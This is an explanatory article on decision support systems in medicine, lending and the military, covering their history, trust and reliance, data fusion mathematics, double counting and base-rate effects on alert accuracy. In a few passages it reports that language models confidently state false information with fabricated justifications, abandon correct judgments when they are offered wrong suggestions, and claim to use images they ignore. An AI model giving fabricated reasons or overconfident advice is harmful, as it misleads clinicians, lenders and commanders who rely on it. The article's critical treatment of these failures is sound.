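# Decision support systems in healthcare, finance and the military, and how far to trust their advice

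## What decision support systems do

A decision support system is software that gives a person advice on a decision which that person, at least formally, still makes. For example, a doctor prescribing a drug sees a warning that it may react badly with another drug the patient takes. A loan officer sees a numerical estimate of the risk that an applicant will not repay, and an officer in a military command post sees a suggested target. Each of them can reject the advice, so the outcome depends on how they use it as well as on how accurate the software is. Users get no benefit from the software if they never follow its advice, but they take on all its errors if they always do.

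Averweg, in *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)*, repeats a definition from a 1978 textbook by Peter Keen and Michael Scott Morton, which describes them as computer systems that bear on decisions where analytical aids can help but the manager's judgment is essential. This need for judgment separates decision support from full automation. The distinction between decision support and simply displaying data is less clear.

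### Between a display and an automatic system

A plain information display supplies facts and leaves the conclusions to the reader. A chart of a patient's temperature is a display, but adding the line "infection likely" makes it a source of advice too. Plenty of software falls between the two. A ward list with the highest-risk patients at the top is advice about whom to see first, even if its builders didn't think of it that way. Business researchers have used the term "decision support system" broadly enough to include plain displays. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* summarises a field study in which Steven Alter sorted 56 systems into seven types, ranging from "file drawer" systems that only give access to data to "suggestion models" that work out a specific decision. File drawer systems give the user no suggestion to follow or reject, although their data may be wrong.

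At the other end, software acts without human approval. When stock falls below a set level, a warehouse program can calculate how much to order and send the order. When a card payment looks fraudulent, a bank's software can block it immediately. Software that announces an action and carries it out unless somebody objects within, say, ten seconds is harder to classify. A person can veto the action, but whether they really make a decision depends on whether they have enough time to find a reason to object. The words "at least formally" in the definition cover such cases, as well as officials who approve every recommendation without reading it.

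### The forms that advice takes

The simplest form of decision support is an alert. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes hospital software that can warn staff of early signs that a patient is deteriorating, or of a dangerous combination of drugs. An alert for deterioration is usually based on a score for how likely or how serious something is, and it goes off when the score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is a risk of 20%, a patient at 19% and a patient at 1% look the same to the nurse, since neither sets off the alert. The absence of an alert is also a form of advice, and staff can easily take it to mean that the patient is fine.

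A score on its own gives the user more information than a recommendation does, but leaves the user to decide what to do. A lender's software might put an applicant's chance of default at 8%. Whether that is too high depends on the interest rate, the size of the loan and the losses the lender can bear, none of which the score includes. Once the lender sets a cut-off, the score becomes in effect a recommendation to approve or decline. A ranking gives only the order of the cases, without their scores, so the borrower at the top of a list for review may still be safe if everyone on the list is.

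Other systems identify the problem. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a 2026 review of diagnostic errors, describes clinical software that combines two forms of advice by listing possible diagnoses and ranking them. Some systems go further and recommend a course of action. This section's military example comes from Daly's (2002) master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*. In the study, 40 people in a simulated command post managed forces against an attacker. They could accept the software's recommended actions one at a time or in groups, or do the targeting by hand.

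A language model answers in ordinary prose, so it can give any of these forms of advice in one reply and add its reasons, which a bare figure such as 8% lacks. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, warns commanders that language models can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it, which may make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

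Systems also differ in when they give advice. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists "critiquing" alongside alerting and diagnosing as functions of clinical systems. Critiquing software needs a plan to comment on, so the clinician has already formed a judgment by the time the advice arrives. Software that shows its diagnosis first may influence the clinician's judgment as it forms.

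### From air defence to language models

Nobody has settled which decision support system came first. Power, in *What was the first computerized decision support system (DSS)?*, chooses SAGE, the computerised air-defence network that North America completed in 1962, but acknowledges that others would name the UNIVAC program that forecast the 1952 US presidential election, or Scott Morton's work at Harvard. In 1966 Scott Morton ran an early test of whether managers would use a model to make a recurring decision. He had marketing and production managers plan the output of laundry equipment with a light pen on an interactive screen, linked by modem to two mainframe computers.

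In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) set out which decisions software should support. They borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's three phases of decision-making: intelligence (noticing that something calls for a decision), design (working out the options) and choice. A decision is fully structured if explicit rules can handle all three phases. In their example of reordering stock, a rule detects the shortage, a formula gives the quantity, and the answer needs no further thought. A decision is semi-structured if rules can handle only one or two phases, and unstructured if they can handle none, as when deciding whether to buy another company. They combined this scale with a second one, the level of management, which runs from controlling specific tasks through controlling resources to strategic planning.

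They saw the greatest potential for interactive systems in semi-structured decisions, where the machine could handle the phases that followed rules and the manager could handle the rest. They also expected the boundary between the two to move. Reordering stock had once been the work of a well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did it better on average for standard items. Their other argument, which still bears on the difference between advice and display, was that most managers had enough information but lacked good ways of processing it, so more accurate or more detailed reports would only swamp them.

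The paper calls its systems "Management Decision Systems". Power traces the phrase "decision support system" to the version published in the *Sloan Management Review* the same year, but Averweg credits Keen with coining it in the late 1970s.

In medicine, a group at the University of Leeds developed a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain, an unusually well-defined problem. According to the commentary *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the condition is common and has few likely causes, doctors diagnose it mostly from symptoms and physical signs, and surgery usually reveals the actual cause. Staff entered the patient's history and examination findings, and the program used Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate the probability of each of seven diseases. In *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, de Dombal, Leaper and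 colleagues (1972) reported testing it on 304 patients as they came in. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient.

The program was less accurate in Scotland. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, ran it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals and found it right in only 48 to 59% of them, with 56 to 62% for an amended version. The clinicians were right in 65%, and Sutton concluded that programs of this type had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. The clinicians' figure was also well below the one from Leeds, so differences in the patients or the scoring probably explain part of the program's drop. Still, a doctor in Scotland who relied on the program as much as its Leeds results justified would have been following advice that was less accurate than the clinicians' own diagnoses.

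Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s. Specialists supplied several hundred if-then rules about bacterial infections, and the program chained them together to identify likely organisms and recommend antibiotics. Doctors could ask it to explain its reasoning, and it would show the rules it had used. It never went into routine clinical use.

Lending had changed earlier and with less fuss. From the late 1950s, the American firm Fair, Isaac and Company sold lenders scorecards that gave applicants points for each characteristic, based on how past borrowers with that characteristic had repaid. A clerk could add up the points and compare the total with a cut-off. Part of a judgment that had belonged to an experienced officer became a sum, which is the shift Gorry and Scott Morton described.

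Machine learning greatly extended the statistical approach. The software finds patterns in past cases, including images and text, without a specialist having to write the rules. However, users can seldom inspect the reasons for a particular piece of advice as they could with a scorecard or MYCIN's rules. In the 2020s, language models made readable reasons available again, but these may not be the reasons that produced the answer.

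### Four stages that software can take over

Two systems labelled "decision support" may leave very different amounts of work to the user. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each can be automated to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system may automate some functions more than others. To help with a choice, for instance, software may list all the options, narrow them to a few, or suggest just one.

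The Leeds program automated analysis heavily and the other stages hardly at all. A doctor gathered the information at the bedside. The program's probabilities informed the decision but did not settle it, since a 70% chance of appendicitis is not enough to determine whether to operate tonight or wait until morning. A surgeon then acted on the decision.

For a typical credit score, gathering information is also largely automatic, because the software fetches the applicant's record. The loan officer still chooses whether to approve the loan if the lender supplies only the score. If the lender adds a cut-off, the software makes most of that choice, and the officer can only override the result.

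The software in Daly's simulated command post went furthest along the sequence. It presented the situation and proposed an action, so participants only had to approve it unless they chose to do the targeting by hand.

The stages help to locate errors. If an enemy feeds false data into a military system, the error enters at the gathering stage, and a sound analysis of that data can still produce a sensible-looking recommendation. A user who examines only the recommendation may never notice. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes people's work instead of simply removing some of it. In all three cases, the more stages the software covers, the more the user's job shifts from deciding to checking.

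### Trust and reliance

How well users check a system's advice depends partly on what they think of the system. In *Trust in automation*, a much-used 2004 review, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour. Doctors trust interaction warnings if they believe the warnings are usually right, and rely on a warning when they change a prescription because of it. Reliance is easiest to see when user and system disagree, because when they agree, the user might have made the same choice without the advice. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the user follows the system.

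*Over-reliance* means following the system more often than would give the best expected result, and *under-reliance* means following it less often than that. Lee and See describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers, which was under-reliance if the controllers did the job better. Lee and See also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew over-relied on a malfunctioning navigation system. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

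Many studies use the terms differently, calling each acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance and each rejection of right advice under-reliance, and the difference matters. Suppose that when a loan officer and a score disagree, the score is right eight times in ten, all mistakes are equally serious, and the officer knows nothing that would help identify the cases where the score is wrong. Following the score every time is then the best policy, but an experimenter who counts accepted errors will record two instances of over-reliance in every ten disagreements.

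Three more terms describe how people depart from the right level:

- *Automation bias* is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking. A doctor sees no warning on the screen and so does not look through the patient's other drugs.
- *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. A loan officer sees the score miss one defaulter and goes back to first impressions, which miss more.
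- An *override* is any decision that departs from the system's advice, wise or not. An officer lends to an applicant whom the software would decline, because she has seen a signed contract for a new job.

Trust is easier to measure than reliance, because a questionnaire takes less work than a record of decisions, but it doesn't always show how much people rely on a system. The two often move together. In Daly's experiment, the correlation between trust and the share of recommendations accepted was 0.68. Daly also lowered trust by giving half of the participants signs that an enemy was tampering with the information, and varied how busy people were. Among the suspicious participants, those with a light load accepted 42% of the recommendations. Those with about two and a half times the load accepted 62%, although they trusted the system no more (3.4 against 3.5 on a six-point scale). Daly's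 explanation is that targeting by hand was the more careful method and busy people had no time for it.

Behaviour shifted by 20 percentage points while the attitude did not change, but there were only ten people in each group. Daly also counted acceptances of all recommendations, including any that a participant would have chosen unaided. The count does not show whether the accepted advice was good, so it cannot be used to judge which group was nearer the right level of acceptance.

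Time pressure can also make people use a system less. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but don't have time to engage it. Both effects make sense if hurried people do whatever is quickest, which would mean accepting advice that is already on the screen but doing without a system that takes effort to set up.

More recent work also distinguishes trust from the quality of decisions. In *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) review 24 studies. In one, an experiment with loan advice, conversational explanations increased both people's trust and their over-reliance. In another, on checking the alignment of medical images, people made better decisions with the software's help, but their trust in it stayed about the same.

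## How many sources become one recommendation

A figure on a user's screen usually comes from many records. A warning that a patient is deteriorating may draw on a heart monitor, a blood test from this morning and a nurse's note from last night. *Data fusion* means combining such sources into one estimate or recommendation. The result can be more accurate than any single source, but it does not show how old each record was, whether two of them had the same origin, or whether they disagreed.

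### From raw records to a prediction

Engineers usually describe how systems combine information from several sources using a model from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a body that linked US military research laboratories. A group of its experts developed the model in the late 1980s, and *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) still calls it the de facto standard. In *Evolution of the JDL Model*, Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023) define data fusion as "the process of combining data to estimate entity states", where an entity can be a patient, an aircraft or a whole battle. They say of the model, "We made it up", and have revised it several times.

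Software first has to align the records in time and place. If two radars' clocks differ by one second, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second appears in two places 250 metres apart. A hospital system has to date a blood test from when the nurse drew the blood, which may be hours before the result reached the record. A lender has to bring balances from different banks to the same date and currency.

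Next, the software decides which records concern the same person or object, a step that engineers call association. *Using T-Norm Based Uncertainty Calculi in a Naval Situation Assessment Application* (2013) describes the sequence for a simulated naval battle. Sensor readings become reports, and one sensor's reports on one object over time become a track. The software then merges tracks that seem to belong to the same ship or aircraft, and predicts how the situation will develop.

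The JDL levels sort these tasks by what the software is trying to estimate:

| JDL level | Patient record | Credit file | Radar track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: signals and features | Remove movement artefacts from a heart trace | Turn each bank's payment codes into standard ones | Separate echoes from noise |
| 1: individual entities | Link results to one patient and estimate her current blood pressure | Link accounts to one applicant and estimate his total debt | Link echoes to one aircraft and estimate its position, speed and type |
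| 2: situation | Relate fever, falling blood pressure and recent surgery to one another | Relate the debts to income and to a co-borrower's debts | Relate the aircraft to civil air routes and nearby ships |
| 3: impact | Predict deterioration with and without treatment | Predict default over the life of the loan | Predict where the aircraft will go and what it could attack |
| 4: the system itself | Detect a loose sensor or a late laboratory feed | Detect that a bank has stopped reporting | Detect that one radar points slightly off |

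Some versions add a Level 5 for the user's own part in the process. Steinberg and colleagues warn that the levels need not run in numerical order. A machine-learning model may go straight from measurements to a situation, and knowledge of the situation can help to identify a single object. For example, an aircraft on a civil air route is more likely to be an airliner. Passing information between levels can also count an expectation twice, as when software labels an ambiguous aircraft hostile because an attack is expected, then treats that label as evidence of an attack.

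### Weighting measurements by their precision

Suppose two radars measure the distance to one aircraft. The first reads 100 km with a variance of 4, and the second reads 105 km with a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared error, so the typical errors are 2 km and 1 km.) If the errors are independent, the best weighted average gives each reading $x_i$ a weight in proportion to the inverse of its variance $\sigma_i^2$:

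$$\hat{x} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

The inverse variances are 0.25 and 1, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The combined estimate is 104 km with a variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the better radar alone.

The Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking moving objects, repeats this calculation as measurements arrive. At each step it predicts the new position from the old position and speed, then takes a weighted average of the prediction and the new measurement. If the prediction has variance $P$ and the measurement has variance $R$, the measurement gets the weight $K = P/(P+R)$, and the variance of the estimate falls from $P$ to $(1-K)P$. With $P = 4$ and $R = 1$, the weight is 0.8 and the new variance is also 0.8.

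Between measurements the filter raises the variance of its estimate, because the aircraft may have turned. If each minute adds 0.5, six minutes without a measurement raise the variance from 0.8 to 3.8, and the next reading (with variance 1) gets 79% of the weight. Old information therefore loses influence automatically. Few patient records or credit files work this way. A diagnosis from 2019 appears as certain as one from yesterday unless somebody has added a rule that discounts older entries.

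The combined variance does not depend on the readings $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the second radar had read 120 km, the estimate would be 116 km and the variance would still be 0.8, even though the gap between the readings would be about nine times the size expected from their stated errors. A display that shows only "116 km, variance 0.8" would look as reassuring as before.

### Updating a probability

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a track is hostile, the usual tool is Bayes' rule, which the Leeds program for abdominal pain also used. In the form that suits several reports, it reads:

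$$\text{odds after the reports} = \text{odds before} \times LR_1 \times LR_2$$

The likelihood ratio ($LR$) of a report is how many times more probable the report is if the track is hostile than if it is not. Suppose 1% of tracks in an area are hostile, and two reports suggest that one track is hostile, with likelihood ratios of 20 and 10. The prior odds are 1 to 99. The first report raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. The second raises them to 200 to 99, or about 67%.

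Suppose 100 of 10,000 tracks are hostile, and the first kind of report appears for 80% of hostile tracks and 4% of the others. That is 80 hostile tracks and 396 harmless ones, so even a strong report leaves the probability that a track is hostile at 17%. If the second kind appears for 70% of hostile tracks and 7% of the others, 56 hostile tracks and about 28 harmless ones have both reports.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reports are independent once we know whether the track is hostile. If the second report comes from an analyst who read the first and passed it on, it would have appeared whether or not the track was hostile. Its likelihood ratio, given the first report, is 1, and the probability stays at about 17%. If the analyst added some knowledge of her own, worth a ratio of 2, the probability rises to about 29%. The screen may show "two sources, hostile" in all of these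 cases. A commander who would act at 67% might wait at 17%, so the origin of the second report matters more here than refining the arithmetic. The output also depends on the quality of the prior and the ratios, which only calibration against real outcomes can establish.

### When sources contradict each other

Bayes' rule needs probabilities even where nobody has them. Dempster-Shafer theory relaxes this requirement by letting a source divide its support among sets of possibilities, including the set of all of them, which stands for "don't know". *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (Cohen, 2013) gives the example of a texture in aerial photographs that belongs to a building 70% of the time. If there is a 30% chance that the statistics don't apply to the region in question, the support becomes 49% for a building, 21% for something else and 30% for "either".

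Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their supports and assigning each product to whatever the two sets have in common. Some pairs have nothing in common, and their products add up to the conflict, $K$. The rule throws the conflict away and scales up the rest:

$$m_{12}(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a case where Dempster's rule goes badly wrong, which is described in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumour, and the other gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a tumour. They share only the tumour diagnosis, and multiplying their weights for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) calculates the conflict as 0.9999, so scaling up the remainder gives 0.0001/0.0001 = 1. The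 combined diagnosis is a tumour with certainty, though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory from Arthur Dempster's work, replied that the answer follows from the inputs. The first doctor gave no support to concussion and the second gave none to meningitis, so if both are perfectly reliable, a tumour is the only remaining possibility. Bayes' rule gives the same result if one reads the figures as likelihoods. Since experts are not perfectly reliable, Shafer would discount their reports by moving some support to "don't know". *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) calls this reply convincing.

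Cohen is less satisfied. He replaces the doctors with two intelligence analysts who disagree in the same way, and discounts one by 1% and the other by 2%. Support for the shared, unlikely answer falls from 100% to about 1%, while the two favourites get 66% and 32%. A one-point difference in assumed reliability therefore makes one analyst's answer twice as credible as the other's. With discounts of 29% and 30%, the favourites get about 42% and 40%, which seems fairer. But most people would take the disagreement itself as a sign that an analyst is unreliable, and the theory doesn't allow this because the discounts must be set before anyone sees the reports.

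Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give conditions under which two sources should not be combined at all. One is that a conclusion supported by one source is incompatible with every conclusion the other supports. The two doctors meet this condition, because meningitis is incompatible with both of the second doctor's diagnoses. For a user, "these sources conflict, no combined estimate" would be much better advice than being told that a tumour is certain.

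### Fusion that software learns from examples

In the methods so far, an engineer chooses the rule for combining the inputs, whereas machine-learning systems learn it from past cases. *MoE-Health* (2025) lists three common designs. Early fusion puts all the inputs into one model from the start. Late fusion trains a separate model for each type of data and combines their outputs, for instance as the weighted sum $p = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2$. In joint fusion, separate parts of the model process different types of data, such as text and images, but are trained together to produce one answer.

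Training rewards correct answers regardless of how the model reaches them, so a model trained jointly on several inputs can neglect one of them. *UniMod* (2026) shows this in medical models that combine text and images. Glaucoma was easier to detect from text. A text-only model scored 0.814 and an image-only model 0.734, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every sick patient is ranked above every healthy one. In one jointly trained model, the training error of the combined answer fell to 0.026 while that of the image part stayed at 0.774, so the model met its training goal without learning to diagnose from the image.

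Larger models also rely more on text than on images. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced either the text or the image with a misleading one in systems that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded. Changing the text did more damage in every system. When MedGemma, a medical model, received the wrong image with the original text, its accuracy fell only from 0.76 to 0.72. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a model without access to the X-rays answered 55.3% of questions correctly, while LLaVA-Med, which had access to them, answered 47.9% correctly.

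Still, adding patients' pictures raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points on *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online consultations. But a model that uses images well on average can ignore the one that matters for a particular patient. Anyone who runs such a system can check by submitting the case again without the image, or with another patient's. If the answer and the stated confidence don't change, a phrase like "based on the scan and the notes" is misleading. With a lender's model that has over 20,000 variables, the user would learn even less from a list of inputs about which ones mattered.

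Language models combine whatever is in their input (notes, search results, the output of other programs) without explicit weights. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured the weights indirectly, by recording the probability a model gave each answer before and after it received an outside suggestion. Bayes' rule would give the model's earlier odds a weight of 1, but on arithmetic problems the weight lay between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models moved too far towards the suggestion. In the hostile-track example, where the prior is 1%, a weight of 0.4 on the prior odds would let the first report alone raise the probability to 76% instead of 17%.

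Asking models to check answers did not reliably stop them from adopting wrong ones. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to judge it then adopted the same answer in 93 to 100% of cases when it was offered as a suggestion. A user who asks a language model whether a source is right and gets a sensible reply therefore still doesn't know whether the model took that reply into account in its recommendation.

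### What the combined figure hides

Double counting is hard to notice because copies of one source look like agreement between several. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier notes, with about half of the duplicated words coming from notes by other authors. If a second doctor and a therapist copy a mistaken diagnosis into their own notes, software that counts mentions will treat it as three independent diagnoses.

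Networks of sensors can count the same evidence more than once. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two machines that take turns sending each other their estimates, each treating the other's as new evidence. If both start with a variance of 1, four messages reduce it to 0.125, even though neither machine has made a new observation and the two original observations justify 0.5 at best.

Partly dependent sources also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. When $k$ sources have normally distributed errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, they provide as much information as $k/[1+(k-1)\rho]$ independent sources. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses this standard result as a starting point. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent sources, and adding more with the same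 correlation would never bring the total above 2.

If nobody knows the correlation, engineers can use a cautious rule called covariance intersection, which replaces the sum of the inverse variances with a weighted average of them:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\omega}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1-\omega}{\sigma_2^2}, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1$$

In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), the rule fuses two estimates, each with a variance of 1, into one with the same variance, while the formula for independent sources would give 0.5. For the two radars above, the rule keeps the better reading. It protects against false confidence by discarding any information the second source added.

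Language models vary in how well they handle copies of the same report. Shao and colleagues gave several models six reports from two sources and stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined the reports in almost exactly the mathematically correct way. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three identical copies as about 2.9 separate reports. Telling it to count each source once helped in that case, but the same instruction made Opus and Sol worse when the reports were independent.

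Real records seldom state plainly that one source depends on another. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 evidence from one clinical trial of a migraine drug, a later paper on the same trial, and a paper on a different trial. When asked which paper came from an independent trial, the model was right ten times out of ten. When asked in a separate session to weigh the evidence, it marked the later paper on the same trial as independent support five times out of five. The result was the same on two other medical topics. On two further topics, showing study identifiers and telling the model to group papers by trial cut the error rate from four in five to none. The study tested only a handful of topics, but the remedy is easy to apply.

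A display should therefore show the number of independent observations next to the number of reports, for example "three notes, one examination". If it doesn't, the user can ask who made the original observation and how, then reassess the evidence without the repeats.

**Stale entries** often come from copying as well. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied an American intensive care unit where half the text in junior doctors' daily notes was copied. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes with test results, orders and drug records, and found errors in 86% of the notes. Most of the 521 errors were omissions, such as a current antibiotic missing from the plan, but 58 were statements that had once been true. One note reported that a patient's oxygen measure had improved "today" and that staff were stopping a heart drug. The measure had since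 fallen, and staff had restarted the drug.

The date of the note would not have exposed this error, because the note was new. Users need to know when the observation was made, and software that uses only the time of the latest edit will treat old facts as new. A sensible check is to ask whether the one or two entries on which the recommendation most depends could have changed since somebody last looked. How old an entry can be depends on what it records, since a potassium level may be useless after a day while a blood group can still be used years later.

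**Wrong matches** introduce errors before any averaging starts. Software usually accepts a match when the differences between two records are small compared with the expected errors. In crowded airspace, or among people who share a name and an address, several candidates may pass that test. If the readings of 100 and 105 km came from two different aircraft, the combined estimate would give a position where there may be no aircraft, but its variance would still be 0.8. A father's unpaid loan in his son's credit file can give the son a precise but wrong score. The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, probably matched another aircraft's identification signal to the airliner.

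When software has matched records to the wrong person, adding more of that person's records doesn't correct the error and increases confidence in the match. Displays should show which details the match is based on and whether there was a close second candidate. One detail that doesn't fit is worth more of the user's attention than several that do. A loan officer, for example, can ask the applicant whether he ever held the account in question, which takes a minute and uses a source the software doesn't have.

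**Missing data** is the norm. In the hospital data behind *MoE-Health*, only 37.4% of admissions had all three types of data the model used: measurements over time, chest X-rays and clinical notes. Software often fills a gap with a placeholder, such as the average or a normal value. If nobody measured a patient's lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), that patient may then look the same as one whose lactate was normal. In finance, a credit file without missed payments may belong to a reliable borrower or to one whose landlord and lenders never report payments.

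Missing data can itself be informative, because clinicians choose which tests to order. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025) treats the pattern of available data as evidence about the patient. This can improve predictions, but the score then partly reflects how worried the doctors already were, so a doctor who takes it as a second opinion counts her own suspicion twice.

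More inputs don't guarantee a better answer either. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) found that adding scans and gene activity to basic clinical data brought only limited and inconsistent gains in lung and kidney cancer datasets where placeholders filled the gaps. The display should show which inputs were missing and what the software substituted for them. If the software allows it, the user can enter a plausible bad result for a missing test. If the recommendation changes, that is a reason to order the test before acting on the recommendation.

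Averaging sources hides how much they disagree. Two models that put a patient's risk at 5% and 95% have the same mean as two models that both say 50%, but at least one model in the first pair is almost certainly wrong. Cohen distinguishes two reasons sources disagree. If the cause is random noise, averaging is right because the errors tend to cancel. If one source relies on a false premise, averaging carries its error into the result, so it is better to find and correct the premise.

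The size of the gap helps to tell which it is. For two independent measurements, divide the squared difference by the sum of the variances:

$$d^2 = \frac{(x_1 - x_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

If the stated variances are right and the errors follow a normal distribution, $d^2$ exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The radar readings of 100 and 105 km give a $d^2$ of 5, which is suspicious. Readings of 100 and 120 km give 80, which chance cannot reasonably explain. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends monitoring such statistics and treating values that stay too high as a sign of an overlooked correlation, a timing error or a wrong model of the noise.

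Users who can't see the variances can still ask for each source's answer alongside the combined one. When the answers are far apart, it helps to ask which source might be wrong, and why. The cause is often an old reading or a record about someone else, and the user can usually check for both faster than the software's builders could.

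## Testing the advice where it will be used

Tracing a figure to its source can expose a mistake in a single case, but finding out how often a system is right requires comparing its advice with the outcomes of many cases, preferably from the place where people will use it. The Leeds program for abdominal pain did far worse in Scotland than in Leeds, so a system that does well in one place may do poorly in another.

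*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) sets out an order for testing a medical system. Developers first test the software on past cases, then on cases from other places and later dates. Next, they run it on live cases without showing anyone its output. A small study with real users follows, then a randomised trial, and then monitoring for as long as the software is in use. The same order would suit a bank or an army nearly as well. A hospital or lender that buys a finished product may have only the developer's results from the early steps. It then has to carry out the remaining steps itself, even if the law doesn't require it to.

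### What counts as a correct answer

A test needs a defined outcome, and the choice of definition can change the result a good deal. Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, has no single agreed definition. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied a model from Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of hospital records software. They took its predictions for 198,494 hospital visits and compared them with three definitions. Between 1.2% and 2.9% of the visits counted as sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.94 under one definition and 0.85 under another. (AUC is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

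Lenders also have to choose how to define default. A borrower who falls 90 days behind and then repays everything is a defaulter under some definitions and a profitable customer under others. Any outcome definition should also state a period, because "sepsis within eight hours" and "sepsis at some point during the stay" are different predictions.

The test cases should be consecutive cases from the site, including those with missing inputs, since leaving out awkward records usually makes the software look better than it is. An alert's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that set it off, and its *specificity* is the share of other cases that do not. Estimates of both are uncertain when the test is small. If the software catches 60 of 100 patients with sepsis, its real sensitivity could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. If 3% of patients have sepsis, a hospital needs about 3,300 patients to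 find those 100.

### Why most alerts about rare events are wrong

A nurse who sees an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is its *positive predictive value* (PPV), and it depends on the *base rate*, meaning how common the condition is among the cases the software examines. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and base rate $b$:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

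Here is what happens in 10,000 cases if the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 95%:

| Base rate | True cases | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The software has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in every row. By Bayes' rule, an alert multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by the likelihood ratio, 0.90/0.05 = 18, so very small odds stay small. If a developer tests the same software on a collection in which half the cases are positive, the PPV is 95%, but that figure doesn't apply to a hospital where 1% of patients have the condition.

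For rare events, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. At a base rate of 0.1% and a specificity of 95%, raising the sensitivity to 100% leaves only 2% of alerts correct. To make half of the alerts correct, the developer would have to raise the specificity to about 99.9%.

Sepsis occurs in a few percent of hospital visits, so even a good model produces mostly false alerts. That may be acceptable if each alert takes a nurse two minutes at the bedside. It is harder to accept if staff respond with antibiotics, or if the alerts are so frequent that staff stop reading them.

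Card fraud is rarer still. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, this software would flag about 500 honest payments for every nine frauds it caught. Catching nine frauds might justify texting 500 honest customers to confirm their payments, but it probably wouldn't justify blocking their cards.

If a military system that labels vehicles as hostile has a PPV of 2%, about 98 of every 100 vehicles it labels are harmless, and nobody can undo an attack on one. The base rate also changes from place to place, and the PPV changes with it even when the detector works equally well everywhere. If a detector's hostile labels are right two times in three on a battlefield where a tenth of the vehicles are hostile, they would be right less than one time in 50 on a road where one vehicle in 1,000 is hostile. An officer therefore needs an estimate of what share of vehicles in the area are hostile, which a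 claim that the detector is "95% accurate" does not supply.

### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

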